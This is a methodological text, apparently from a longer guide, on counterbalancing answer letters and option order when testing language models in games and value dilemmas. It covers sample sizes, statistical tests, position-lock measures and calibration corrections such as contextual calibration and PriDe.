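Redrawing the order doesn't solve the same problem for letters. A player who always answers J will produce the left-hand column if J keeps its meaning throughout each game. One remedy is to give the model prepared histories, instead of letting them develop during play, and to present each history equally often in every variant. Pal and colleagues did something similar when they asked separately for a response to each possible outcome of the previous round.

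Changing which action a letter names during a game is much riskier. Affonso's supplementary note on labels mentions this possibility, with J standing for "cooperate" in one round and F in the next. The main text describes the labels as drawn once per trial, and its example prompt uses J and F consistently, so it is unclear whether their meanings actually changed during a game.

If the labels changed between rounds, the history would need to be translated into the current labels. Suppose an opponent cooperates every round while the cooperative letter alternates. A history that keeps the original letters reads J, F, J, F. Under the current rules, this looks like an opponent who switches between cooperation and defection. A model that copied the opponent's last letter would defect instead of cooperating.

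Rewriting the whole history in the current letters removes the contradiction only if every round starts a new conversation, because in a continuing conversation the model's earlier replies still contain the old letters. It is simpler to keep the same assignment for an entire game and change it between games.

### How many replies and how many variants

For a rate p estimated from n independent replies, the usual margin of a 95 percent confidence interval is

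1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin is widest when p is one half. Foster's 40 replies in each of 12 variants make 480, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/480) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. With 10 replies per variant, or 120 in total, the margin is about 9 points. A margin of 3 points would take about 89 replies per variant.

Comparing groups of replies takes more replies than estimating the overall rate with the same precision. To measure the effect of listing order, for example, the experimenter compares one half of the replies with the other half, and the margin of error for that difference is twice the margin for the overall rate.

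| Quantity, near one half | 40 replies per variant | 10 replies per variant |
|---|---|---|
| Rate over all 12 variants | ±4.5 points | ±9 points |
| Difference between the two listing orders | ±9 points | ±18 points |
| Rate in a single variant | ±15 points | ±31 points |

An experiment with 10 replies per variant can therefore detect an order effect of 50 points but will often miss an effect of 10 points. Foster chose the smaller number of replies for the three commercial models to limit the cost, since each variant had to run in 18 combinations of payoffs and role. That came to 18 × 120 = 2,160 decisions per model, compared with 8,640 at the larger number.

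Collecting more replies to one prompt can't replace testing more variants. In one of Foster's games, Top paid Row up to $400. When Qwen answered immediately, it chose Top in 45 percent of replies to one variant and 92.5 percent of replies to another. The average over all 12 variants was 67.3 percent. Even ten thousand replies to the first variant alone would not show how far its rate is from that average.

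The standard error, which measures the typical error of an estimate, shows the trade-off. Let s be the standard deviation of the true rates across possible variants, and w the standard deviation of single replies within a variant. With V variants and m replies to each, the standard error of the average is roughly

√(s²/V + w²/(Vm)).

Collecting more replies shrinks only the second term. Suppose s is 15 points and w is about 50. One variant with 480 replies has a standard error of 15.2 points, and collecting ten times as many replies reduces it only to 15.0. Spreading the original 480 replies over 12 variants reduces it to 4.9. The formula treats the variants as a random sample of possible prompts. A crossed set will often do better, because its letter and position effects push in opposite directions across variants.

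The margin of 4.5 points covers only chance variation in the replies to those 12 prompts, not variation from using other letters or wordings. A study with three label pairs therefore gives a better idea of how much its result depends on the labels than a study with one pair and three times as many replies.

Extra replies add even less when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Kang classed a question pair as saturated if the model gave one answer a probability above 0.99 at more than half of the measured points. Of 18 question pairs asked directly, 17 were saturated. When one answer is that likely, forty replies to a prompt give little more information than one. In his runs at temperature 0, Foster scheduled only one reply per variant in each game and compared the replies to see how choices differed between presentations.

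The margins are also valid only if the replies are independent, so each decision in a one-round game needs a new conversation. In Foster's task with stated probabilities, when the two letters were supposed to be equally likely and the models could see their previous choices, five of the six models switched letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. If the choices had been independent, the models would have switched about half the time. An overall share close to 50 percent for each letter would not have revealed this dependence.

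### When a shared label or order helps the players

Counterbalancing treats labels and order as a nuisance, but in some games they are the only useful information. In a pure coordination game, the players earn the same amount whenever they choose the same action and nothing otherwise. For example, two people who can't communicate might each choose one of two meeting places and win a point if they meet.

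The payoffs give neither player a reason to prefer one place. Players who satisfy the invariance requirement will therefore choose each place half the time and meet only half the time. They can do better if one place stands out to both. Thomas Schelling argued that people often solve such problems by choosing a focal point, an outcome that stands out for reasons other than the payoffs.

Whether a label or a position can serve as a focal point depends on what the two players see. The next table shows how often two identical players would meet if each followed a simple rule. "Separate" means a coin flip sets the feature independently for each player.

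| What the players see | Both choose the first option | Both choose the letter J |
|---|---|---|
| Same letters, same order | 100% | 100% |
| Same letters, separate orders | 50% | 100% |
| Separate letter assignments, places in the same order | 100% | 50% |
| Separate letter assignments and orders | 50% | 50% |

The first row measures whether the players can coordinate with all the cues available. The two middle rows show which cue they rely on. In the last row, no rule can beat 50 percent on average, because nothing in the prompts connects one player's view with the other's. Randomising everything separately for each player therefore removes the ability to coordinate, which the experiment is meant to test.

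However, success in the first row doesn't show that the players reasoned about each other, because two copies of a model with a strong position bias will also meet every time. The experimenter can test for this with two versions of the prompt, one stating that the other player sees the options in the same order and one stating that a coin flip sets the other player's order. A player who uses the order to coordinate has a reason to choose the first option only in the first version, while a player with a simple position bias will choose it in both.

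A second test is to offer the same two options without another player. If the model picks J in 55 percent of replies in this test but in 95 percent when it has to match another player's choice, the matching task has increased its use of J. If it picks J in 95 percent of replies both times, a preference for the letter is enough to explain the result.

People also respond to cues of this kind, including in competitive games. Foster cites *Naïve Strategies in Competitive Games* by Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller (1997), *Fatal Attraction* by Crawford and Iriberri (2007), and *Predictable Effects of Visual Salience in Experimental Decisions and Games* by Li and Camerer (2022).

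Crawford and Iriberri studied hide-and-seek games, in which the seeker wants to choose the same place as the hider and the hider wants to choose a different one. The players have no common interest in meeting, so a place that stands out can't help them coordinate, and responding to its salience may make a player easier to predict. The same label can therefore help a player in one game and harm them in another.

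*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies focal points in language models, building on human research that includes the Amsterdam and Nottingham coordination games of Bardsley and colleagues (2010). It describes two explanations of focal points. In level-k and cognitive hierarchy theories, players guess what a less sophisticated player would choose and respond to that. In theories of team reasoning, players ask which choice would work best for both of them.

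If a model reasons in levels, its guess about a naive player could come from its own letter preference or position bias, and a shared bias would then become the basis for coordination. A team reasoner could pick a cue that it doesn't favour when choosing alone. Comparing a model's solo choices with its choices when trying to match another player would help to distinguish the two kinds of reasoning.

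Affonso's 38 games include one that requires players to converge on a salient option, or focal point, without communicating. Across the 25 models, the coordination score ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, but this score is a poor measure of focal-point coordination because it also covers Stag Hunts, matching pennies and the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to match but each prefers a different option. Many of the games also had several rounds, so players could coordinate by looking at earlier choices. It is also unclear from the description of the random ordering whether both players saw the same order.

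The Battle of the Sexes also needs counterbalancing because each option favours a different player. In the example prompts from Akata and colleagues, both players see J first, and J is the option player 1 prefers. A model that always chose the first option would look stubborn as player 1 and generous as player 2. Affonso used a second version of the game that swaps which option favours which player. Averaging the two versions would prevent a fixed preference for one option from looking like stubbornness.

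Akata and colleagues changed the payoffs in steps until the other option became the preferred one, and GPT-4 switched from always choosing the first option to always choosing the other. A fixed preference for a letter or position can't explain this, because the labels stayed in place when the payoffs changed. The team also combined different letters with points, dollars or coins, and randomised the order of the options. Against a program that alternated between the options, GPT-4 always chose its own preferred option, so it coordinated in half the rounds in every combination.

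The earlier Prisoner's Dilemma checks used a program that defected once and then always cooperated. The rate of mutual cooperation was at most 0.1 in all but two combinations, both of which used coins. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 had no letter preference, since a modest preference would hardly show when the model defects almost every time.

The team also left six smaller open models, including Falcon-40b and Llama 2 13B, out of the main experiments because they chose the first option more than 95 percent of the time, whatever it was. Leaving out models that don't respond to the payoffs is reasonable, but the results then apply only to models that passed this test. A study that does the same should report how many models failed.

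### Common mistakes

Many designs reverse only one feature, or reverse two at once. The next table shows the cooperation rates, across the four K and Q prompts above, of a player who always answers K and one who always takes the first option.

| Prompts used | What changes | Always answers K | Always takes the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | Letters swap, cooperation stays first | 50% | 100% |
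| 1 and 2 | Order reverses, letters keep their meaning | 100% | 50% |
| 1 and 3 | Cooperation changes both letter and position | 50% | 50% |
| All four | Letters and order change separately | 50% | 50% |

The average still contains the full position bias if the prompts swap the letters but always list cooperation first, and the full letter preference if they reverse the order without swapping the letters.

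Prompts 1 and 3 are the most misleading pair. Both simple players cooperate 50 percent of the time, so the design looks balanced, but as shown earlier, an experimenter can't tell the two players apart from their results. Experimenters often create this design by accident when they keep the sentence "You choose K or Q" and swap the payoffs behind the letters, without noticing that this also moves cooperation from first place to second.

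Scoring answers by letter instead of by action can undo the counterbalancing. If the analysis counts every K as cooperation, a model that defects in all four prompts will seem to cooperate half the time, because K names defection in two of them. A simple check is to run the same scoring code on an artificial player that always chooses the defecting row. If its cooperation rate isn't zero, the conversion from letters to actions is wrong.

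A program can also make errors when it extracts the letter from a longer reply. A model that reasons first may mention both letters, so a program that takes the first one may record an option the model went on to reject. Reading the choice from a fixed closing sentence, as Foster did, avoids this. The letters A and I need special care because they are also English words.

Another mistake is to reverse the list of options but leave the payoff lines where they are. If mutual cooperation always comes first among the payoffs, any tendency to favour the first outcome described will affect every prompt in the same direction. Fixed payoff lines suit a study like that of Ferraz and colleagues, which isolates the effect of the order in the final question. Researchers who want an average free of order effects have to reverse the payoff lines too, either together with the options or independently of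 them.

The instruction on how to reply can bring back an imbalance that the rest of the prompt has removed. If every prompt ends with "for example, K", then K is the last label in every variant, whichever action it names. The instruction should list both letters in the same order as the options, or use a placeholder that isn't one of the labels.

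## Measuring the effects and finding what the average hides

A counterbalanced set of prompts gives a cooperation rate for each variant, and comparing these rates shows how strongly the letters and option order influenced the answers. An average of 50 percent can hide this influence, since it could come from every variant being near 50 or from half being at 0 and half at 100.

### A worked example from GPT-4o

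In the Prisoner's Dilemma prompts that Herr and colleagues counterbalanced, GPT-4o's immediate answer was A in 30.6 percent of runs when A came first and in 75.0 percent when B came first. These two numbers give a rough estimate of both the label effect and the order effect.

GPT-4o chose A 30.6 percent of the time when A was listed first and 75.0 percent of the time when B was listed first. It therefore chose the first-listed option 30.6 percent of the time in the first order and 100 − 75.0 = 25.0 percent in the second, an average of 27.8 percent. Its average share of A was (30.6 + 75.0)/2 = 52.8 percent. Without any bias both averages would be 50 percent, so GPT-4o had a clear bias toward the second option and a very small one toward A.

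The log-odds sum puts the two effects on a common scale. The log-odds of answering A are

- log(0.306/0.694) ≈ −0.82 when A comes first, and
- log(0.750/0.250) ≈ 1.10 when A comes second.

Taking half the sum and half the difference, as in the screening test for letters, gives a letter term of 0.14 and a position term of −0.96. Alone, the position term would make the model choose the first option about 28 percent of the time, and the letter term would make it choose A about 53 percent of the time.

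### What the pooled figures leave out

Each of these percentages is an average over eight prompts, and A was the cooperative action in only some of them. The two percentages can't show whether the position effect depends on the payoffs, because a strong effect in some prompts and none in others could produce the same averages as a moderate effect in all of them.

Herr and colleagues also sorted the same answers by which action A named. GPT-4o chose A 75.0 percent of the time when A was cooperative and 30.6 percent when B was, which by coincidence match the earlier averages. Together, the two sets of averages limit what the underlying rates could be.

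Let t be the percentage share of A when A is cooperative and listed first. Given the average for A listed first, the share of A is about 61 − t when B is cooperative and A is listed first. Given the average for A as the cooperative action, the share is 150 − t when A is cooperative and listed second. The remaining share, when B is cooperative and A is listed second, must equal t. Since every share must be between 0 and 100, t must be between 50 and 61.

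| Cooperative letter | Listed first | Chose A | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 50–61% | 50–61% |
| B | A | 0–11% | 89–100% |
| A | B | 89–100% | 89–100% |
| B | B | 50–61% | 39–50% |

GPT-4o cooperated in 50 percent of runs when cooperation was the first option listed and in about 94 percent when it was the second, regardless of t. The overall cooperation rate of 72.2 percent is about 22 percentage points away from both.

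The position term is also larger when fitted to these four rates, at least 1.4 in size compared with 0.96 from the pooled figures. The pooled calculation mixed prompts where the payoffs favoured A with prompts where they favoured B, and averaging such different probabilities pulls the log-odds towards zero. Experimenters should therefore fit the terms to the rates of the separate variants.

Each of these four rates is itself an average over four pairs of instructions about the players' aims. If order mattered only under some instructions, readers would need the rates for all 16 prompts to see it.

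### Choosing a statistical test

Some differences between variants are due to chance. The right statistical test depends on whether the experimenter wants to compare two groups of replies, look for any difference among all the variants, or estimate several effects together.

Fisher's exact test is for a single comparison. In Foster's matching pennies with a $100 base prize and k = 4, Qwen played Row with immediate answers. It chose Top in 18 of 40 replies when J named Top and came first, and in 31 of 40 when F named Top and came first. Altogether, that is 49 choices of Top and 31 of Bottom. If the letter made no difference, the probability that exactly x of the 49 choices of Top would fall in the first group is

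C(49, x) × C(31, 40 − x) / C(80, 40),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items from n. Adding up the probabilities of all splits no more likely than the observed one gives a p-value of about 0.005.

This means a split at least this unlikely would occur about once in 200 experiments if the letter had no effect. It doesn't mean the letter has a 0.5 percent chance of having no effect, although Herr and colleagues describe p-values that way.

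An experimenter should choose which variants to compare before seeing the results. Twelve variants form 66 pairs, so even if all the variants had the same true rate, about three pairs would have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

Fisher's test also assumes independent replies, which is a problem for the results from Herr and colleagues. They ran each prompt 100 times but analyzed the model's most likely token, which should hardly change between those runs when the model answers immediately. The 800 runs for each listing order are therefore closer to eight observations than to 800.

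The p-value depends heavily on whether runs or prompts are counted as independent observations. With 800 independent runs per order, a gap between 30.6 and 75.0 percent would have a p-value of practically zero. If each prompt counts as one answer, the result is roughly 2 of 8 against 6 of 8, and the p-value is about 0.13. This second calculation is too cautious because it ignores the matching between prompts. The 16 prompts form eight pairs that differ only in order, which a paired test could take into account. Still, the repeated runs provide much less evidence of a general order effect than their number suggests.

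A chi-square test can show whether all the variants could share one choice probability. With m replies to each of V variants, the statistic is

X² = m × Σ(pᵥ − p̄)² / [p̄(1 − p̄)],

where pᵥ is the observed rate in variant v and p̄ is the average rate. For Qwen's 12 variants in the game above, X² is about 46. If the variants shared one probability, it would exceed 19.7 only 5 percent of the time.

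Foster ran this test on the immediate answers of three models at k = 4 and k = 8, and it rejected a common probability in 35 of 36 combinations of model, prize, role and k. The test is a good first check because it can detect any kind of difference, including effects specific to one letter in one position. But it doesn't identify the cause, so the experimenter still has to look at the rates.

A non-significant result is weak evidence of invariance when there are few replies. GPT-6 Luna, reasoning as Column at k = 8 with the $100 prize, chose Left in none of 10 replies to one variant and 7 of 10 replies to another, yet the chi-square test across all 12 variants gave p = 0.12. The chi-square formula is only approximate with so few replies. The experimenter can instead shuffle the replies among the variants many times and count how often the shuffled data vary at least as much as the real data.

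### Regression with only twelve variants

Regression can estimate the letter, position and payoff effects together. Each reply is one row of data, with the chosen action as the outcome. The codes a and b from the log-odds sum record whether cooperation has a particular letter and whether it comes first. An interaction term, b multiplied by the size of the payoff difference, measures whether the order effect changes as the stakes change.

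Replies to the same variant share any peculiarities of that prompt, so the regression should not treat them as independent. The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors by variant. Clustering combines the residuals within each variant before measuring how much they vary, so 40 similar replies to one prompt no longer count as 40 independent observations.

Clustering is reliable when there are many clusters. With 12, the estimate of their variation is itself uncertain and often too small, so ordinary tests find significant effects too often. Foster therefore used a wild cluster bootstrap, which works as follows:

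1. Fit the regression with the effect of interest set to zero, and keep the residuals, the differences between the actual and fitted outcomes.
2. Draw one random multiplier for each variant and apply it to all of that variant's residuals.
3. Add the results to the fitted values to make an artificial data set, and estimate the effect in it.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the artificial effect, relative to its standard error, is at least as large as the real one.

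Foster used multipliers with six possible values, which allow more than two billion combinations for 12 variants. Two values would allow only 2¹² = 4,096.

Foster's regression measured how the probability of choosing Top changes with the logarithm of k. For Gemma playing Row with reasoning, the slope was 0.36 (standard error 0.11, bootstrap p < 0.001), which means the probability rises by about 50 percentage points between k = 2 and k = 8.

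Hardly any variant had a slope near the reported 0.36. At k = 2, Gemma always took the first option, so it chose Top only when Top came first. At the larger prizes, it almost always chose Top in either order. The slope was therefore close to zero when Top came first and about 0.72 when it came second, and 0.36 is the average of the two groups. The regression correctly showed that Gemma responded to the larger prize, but without an interaction between order and k, it could not show that the response appeared only when Top came second.

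### Several ways to average one half

A model that always answers B cooperates in half of a counterbalanced set, just like a model that is balanced between the two actions. The next table compares four players over several games, with every game shown in all four variants.

| Player | Cooperation rate | First-listed share | Share of B | Agreement within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses by a fair coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
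| Always answers B | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Always takes the first option | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Cooperates in half the games and defects in the others | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The last column is the chance that two replies to the same prompt agree. If a player gives one of the two answers with probability p, this chance is p² + (1 − p)². It separates the coin flipper from the other three players, who always give the same reply to the same prompt.

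Foster's immediate answers include a real contrast of this kind. Across all three prize levels, as Row at k = 4, Gemma chose Top in 55.8 percent of replies and Nemotron in 54.2 percent. Two replies to the same prompt agreed 97 percent of the time for Gemma and 55 percent for Nemotron. Gemma's average came mostly from opposite answers to different prompts, while Nemotron's answers varied within each prompt.

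### Position lock in eighteen dilemmas

In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim studied this problem in July 2026 using questions about values instead of games. They wrote 18 dilemmas, each a choice between two options, such as candour and care, or fairness and the greatest total benefit. One dilemma was between competition and cooperation. No rule or law decided the answer, and the options were similar in length and style.

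The team gave the dilemmas in Korean to nine models from five companies and asked for a single-letter answer. Each model answered every dilemma 40 times, with each option labeled A in 20 of those draws and B in the other 20.

They summarised the answers with a concentration index, which they call extremity:

extremity = average over the dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|,

where P is the share of draws that chose a given option. A model that always chooses the same option in each dilemma scores 1, and one whose choices are split evenly in each dilemma scores 0. It is tempting to read a low score as a sign that the model has no strong values.

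A model can answer consistently and still have low extremity, as one dilemma shows. Claude Fable 5 chose the same option in 93 percent of draws, changing its letter when the team swapped the options. Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 draws under each order, so it chose each option exactly 50 percent of the time and the dilemma added nothing to its extremity.

To detect such cases, the team calculated the position-lock fraction, the share of dilemmas in which a model's most common answer letter was the same under both arrangements. An even split between A and B did not count as a lock.

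| Model | Extremity | Locked dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 of 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 of 18 |
| Grok 3 | 0.79 | 2 of 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 of 18 |

The correlation between lock fraction and extremity is −0.986, which Won, Jang and Kim describe as structural rather than as a discovery about models. A fully locked dilemma has P = 0.5 and adds nothing to the extremity index, so the index can hardly exceed one minus the lock fraction. The two would therefore be strongly correlated in almost any set of models with different amounts of locking.

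The dilemmas without a lock are more informative. Opus had an extremity of 0.62 on the seven where its letter followed the content, compared with 0.17 on the other 11. Sonnet's figures were 0.87 and 0.09. Both models therefore showed moderate or strong preferences where the test measured preferences. However, these dilemmas are a selected group, and the results may not show what the models would have chosen in the locked ones.

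### How many locks chance produces

A balanced model that flips a coin will sometimes give the same majority letter under both arrangements. In 20 fair coin flips, the probability of an exact tie is 0.176, which leaves 0.412 for a majority of A and 0.412 for a majority of B. The probability of the same majority twice is

0.412² + 0.412² ≈ 0.339.

A balanced model would therefore appear locked in about 6 of 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek appeared locked in all 18, far more than expected from a balanced model. Opus appeared locked in 11, a count that a balanced model would reach with a probability of only about 0.017. For Sonnet's count of 9, that probability is about 0.12, so the team treats Sonnet's lock as undetermined.

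With an even number of draws per arrangement, the chance level rises as the number grows because ties become rarer. It is 0.28 with 10 draws and 0.38 with 40. With an odd number, ties are impossible and the chance level is exactly 0.5. More draws still help identify a lock because they make it easier to tell a slight majority from a strong one. The team suggests replacing the majority rule with an exact test of the letter split for each dilemma.

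### Measuring the same models again

The team first tested the Claude models through Anthropic's command-line program and DeepSeek through a program that left little room for reasoning. They then retested the three models with the lowest extremity by sending the questions directly to the provider's programming interface (API). In a final condition, they also allowed the models to reason.

| Model | Measure | Original program | Direct API | Reasoning allowed |
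|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Lock fraction | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Opus | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet | Lock fraction | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Sonnet | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | Lock fraction | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek | Extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

DeepSeek has no middle figure because it returned empty answers when it had no room to reason. The same model went from answering by letter in every dilemma to mostly following the content, which is the clearest evidence that a low index can come from the test conditions.

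Most of the change in Opus's extremity came from switching programs, before the team allowed reasoning. Its lock fraction later fell from 0.39 to 0.22, a difference of three dilemmas, and 0.39 was already close to chance. Opus also used reasoning in only 127 of 720 draws in the final condition. The evidence that reasoning removed a lock is therefore much weaker for Opus than for DeepSeek.

The team tested part of the command-line program's influence by adding a system prompt, general instructions placed before the question, to direct API calls. A prompt of the kind used for software agents changed Opus's choice shares by an average of 17 percentage points and Sonnet's by 13. It did not reproduce the answers from the command-line program, so the exact cause of the program's effect remains unknown.

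The system prompt also removed Opus's refusals. In the main direct API test, Opus declined to choose in 74 of 720 draws, often on the grounds that a single letter would misrepresent the decision. Refusals can also create false locks. Haiku declined or hedged in 26 draws of one dilemma, but the team's original software read letters in the text of those replies as choices and counted the dilemma as locked. A stricter rule for reading replies removed that lock.

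A separate test covered four Claude models, including the newer Opus 5. With reasoning allowed and Korean prompts, each model gave the same majority letter under both arrangements in three or four of the 18 dilemmas. This is below the chance level for a balanced model, so it doesn't establish a lock. In English, Opus 5 had at most one such dilemma at every reasoning setting, and its extremity stayed above 0.92. Its overall share of A was still close to one half, because a model that follows the content changes its letter when the options swap places.

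### What the authors decline to claim

Won, Jang and Kim argue that a locked answer is invalid as evidence about a model's values, because the model would have given the same letter even if it had stood for the opposite option. In their view, no single setting reveals a model's true values, including the one where it answers with reasoning. A model's choices can depend on the measurement conditions even when it responds to the content.

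The authors also do not estimate how common locks are when people use these models. The 18 dilemmas are a small set, and the study measured what models say they would choose, not what they do. The authors do not conclude that newer models lock less, since the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in their comparison was one dilemma.

Some comparisons between models remain useful even when locks are present. If two models strongly favour opposite options, a lock can't explain the disagreement, because full locks put both models at 50 percent. Grok 3 had many such disagreements with five other models. Similarly, cooperation rates of 90 and 10 percent in a fully counterbalanced game are good evidence that two models differ. With rates of 50 and 90 percent, the first model may not have responded to the game at all.

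### Looking for locks in a matrix game

The arithmetic behind this result also applies to games because it doesn't depend on what the options mean. An average of 50 percent can be even more misleading in a game, because the equilibrium probability is sometimes one half. In Foster's game at k = 2, the models matched that equilibrium on average without mixing.

Reversing the listing order as well, as in the four-prompt test, shows whether a model is locked to a letter or to a place. Foster's results include both types. At k = 4 with the $100 prize, Gemma's immediate answers as Row always named the first option, whichever letter it had. As Column at k = 8, it behaved differently when the letters were K and Q:

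| Left is called | Listed first | Chose Left | Answered Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| K | Q | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Q | Q | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Q | K | 97.5% | 97.5% |

Gemma answered Q almost every time, but on average it chose Left 53.8 percent of the time. With J and F as the labels in the same game, it chose Left in only 25 percent of replies and did not stick to one letter. A lock on one letter can therefore be specific to one pair of letters in one game, so a model that passes the test in one game may fail it in another.

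The dilemmas had no payoffs, so their lock fractions can't predict how often a model will lock in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A large enough payoff difference can overcome a lock, as it did for Gemma as Row between k = 4 and k = 8. The study also doesn't establish whether the program used to reach a model changes its locks in games. An experimenter could test this by running the same counterbalanced game through two programs. Nor does the study establish whether a history of earlier rounds strengthens or weakens the locks, which an experimenter could test by giving the model prepared histories with the letters assigned both ways.

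### The minimum to report

A study that uses a counterbalanced game should report at least the pooled rate, the rate in every variant, the first-listed share, the share for each letter, and the lock fraction with its chance level. The example below covers Foster's Row players at k = 4, with the $100 prize and immediate answers. To save space, it gives only the lowest and highest of the 12 variant rates.

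| | Gemma | Qwen | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate of Top | 50.0% | 67.3% | 53.8% |
| Lowest and highest variant | 0%, 100% | 45.0%, 92.5% | 27.5%, 80.0% |
| First-listed share | 100% | 49.0% | 49.2% |
| J, when offered with F | 50.0% | 33.8% | 47.5% |
| K, when offered with Q | 50.0% | 66.3% | 62.5% |
| W, when offered with Z | 50.0% | 51.9% | 28.8% |
| Locked pairs of prompts | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

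Each pair in the last row has two prompts that list the letters in the same order but swap the actions they stand for. With 40 replies to each prompt, the chance level is 0.38, or about 2.3 of the 6 pairs.

The other rows show that Gemma chose by position and Nemotron partly by letter, although their pooled rates are similar. Nemotron's 28.8 percent share for W reveals its letter preference because it is based on 160 replies, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The lock fraction alone would not reveal this preference, since Nemotron's three locked pairs are close to the number expected by chance.

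The lock fraction is more useful in a study with many games, where a model may favour A in some and B in others. Those preferences can cancel out in the overall letter shares, but each game would still count as locked. With only six pairs, the lock fraction is a rough measure, and the report should give the number of pairs and of replies to each prompt so that readers can calculate the chance level.

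## Reducing the bias in the model's answers

A researcher who finds a position bias may want to know what the model would choose without it. A company that lets a model negotiate needs it to make the same choice whatever order the software lists the options in. Some methods estimate the unbiased choice without making the model's answers any more consistent, so they don't help the company.

### Correcting the data or changing the agent

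Suppose a model cooperates in 70 percent of its answers when cooperation comes first and in 30 percent when it comes second. Averaging over both orders gives a cooperation rate of 50 percent. But if the company's software always lists cooperation first, its agent will still cooperate 70 percent of the time.

Ferraz and colleagues correct their data by pooling the answers to the four forms of each game. This doesn't change the model, and the next person to use it will probably show it only one form.

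A correction changes an agent's behavior only if software applies it between the model's answer and the action. For example, the software could ask the model under both option orders before every decision, or adjust the model's probabilities before drawing a choice. The company would pay for any extra calls at every decision, rather than once as a researcher does.

### Calibrating with a content-free prompt

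*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) presents an early correction, tested on GPT-3 and GPT-2. The prompts typically contained a few solved examples, such as film reviews marked "Positive" or "Negative", followed by a new review to classify. Reordering the same examples could move the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 tested from 54.3 to 93.4 percent. The models favoured answers that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, or that were common in the training text.

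To measure this bias, the team replaced the new review with "N/A". A model with no bias would give each answer 50 percent, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8 percent. The correction, called contextual calibration, has three steps:

1. Send the prompt with a content-free input such as "N/A" and record the probability of each answer, p₀.
2. Send the real prompt and record the probability of each answer, p.
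3. Divide p by p₀ for each answer and choose the answer with the largest quotient.

Zhao and colleagues averaged p₀ over three content-free inputs. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, but it needs only a few extra calls for each prompt format, because the same p₀ can be used for every input. GPT-3 gained most when sorting texts into 14 topics without examples, where its accuracy rose from 22.0 to 59.7 percent. The models tested are now very old and the tasks had correct answers, so the gain is weak evidence about how current models would behave in games.

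In a matrix game, the nearest thing to "N/A" is the screening prompt in which every outcome pays the same. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma prompt in which J names cooperation and comes first. Suppose the model answers J with probability 0.80 when every outcome pays 3 points, and with probability 0.70 when the prompt contains the real payoffs. The quotients are

- J: 0.70/0.80 = 0.875, and
- F: 0.30/0.20 = 1.5.

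F has the larger quotient, so the corrected answer is to defect. To estimate a cooperation rate instead of a single answer, the experimenter can rescale the quotients to sum to one, which gives 0.875/2.375 ≈ 37 percent. In log-odds, the correction subtracts the 1.39 measured in the screening prompt from the 0.85 measured in the game, leaving −0.54.

This is right only if J gets the same boost in both prompts. The next table compares two invented models and adds the prompt in which F names cooperation and J still comes first. Both models show a boost of 1.39 in the screening prompt, but for one the boost falls to 0.40 when there are real payoffs to compare.

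| Boost for J in the real game | Cooperation is called | Before correction | After correction | Without any bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | J | 70% | 37% | 37% |
| 1.39 | F | 13% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.40 | J | 70% | 37% | 61% |
| 0.40 | F | 51% | 81% | 61% |

The correction brings the two prompts into agreement for the model with the constant boost, but for the other model it subtracts too much and widens the gap from 19 points to 44. An experimenter who ran only the prompt with J as cooperation would see 70 percent from both models and couldn't tell them apart.

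Foster's results for Qwen include a real example, with position in place of the letter. When Qwen played Row with immediate answers and a $100 prize, its choices at k = 2 correspond to a position term of about 1.9. At k = 4, it chose Top in 66 percent of replies when Top came first and 68 percent when Top came second, so there was almost nothing to correct. Correcting these rates with the k = 2 term would change them to about 22 and 93 percent. The calculation is rough because the rates are averages over several label pairs, but the correction would clearly create a large order effect where Foster found hardly any.

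A prompt without content can also introduce a bias of its own. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of testing whether one sentence follows from another. If both sentences read "N/A", the model tends to answer that the second follows from the first, because they match. A model might similarly treat a game with equal payoffs as a coordination puzzle, and pick J because another player seems likely to pick J.

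### Estimating the label prior with PriDe

Zheng and colleagues avoid content-free prompts. Their method, PriDe (short for debiasing with prior estimation), uses real questions and moves the options from letter to letter. It relies on the product described earlier:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option).

If every option stands behind every letter equally often, the beliefs contribute the same amount to each letter's average log-probability. Any difference that remains between the letters must come from the prior. The procedure is as follows:

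1. Take a small share of the questions, typically 5 percent. Ask each one n times, where n is the number of options, so that each option stands behind each letter once.
2. For each of these questions, average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the n versions. Take the exponentials and rescale them to sum to one. This is the prior for that question.
3. Average the priors over these questions.
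4. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by its average prior, and rescale.

In the second invented model above, the log-odds of answering J are 0.85 when J is the label for cooperation and −0.05 when F is. Their average is 0.40, which is the true boost in that game, whereas the screening prompt gave an estimate of 1.39. Reordering the game itself therefore corrects for a boost that depends on the payoffs. Step 4 brings the problem back because it applies the prior to other questions. A prior estimated from Foster's game at k = 2 would mislead at k = 4 just as much as the screening prompt did.

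Step 1 also keeps the letters in their usual order and changes which option follows each letter. In a game, the prior would therefore apply only to prompts that list the letters in that order.

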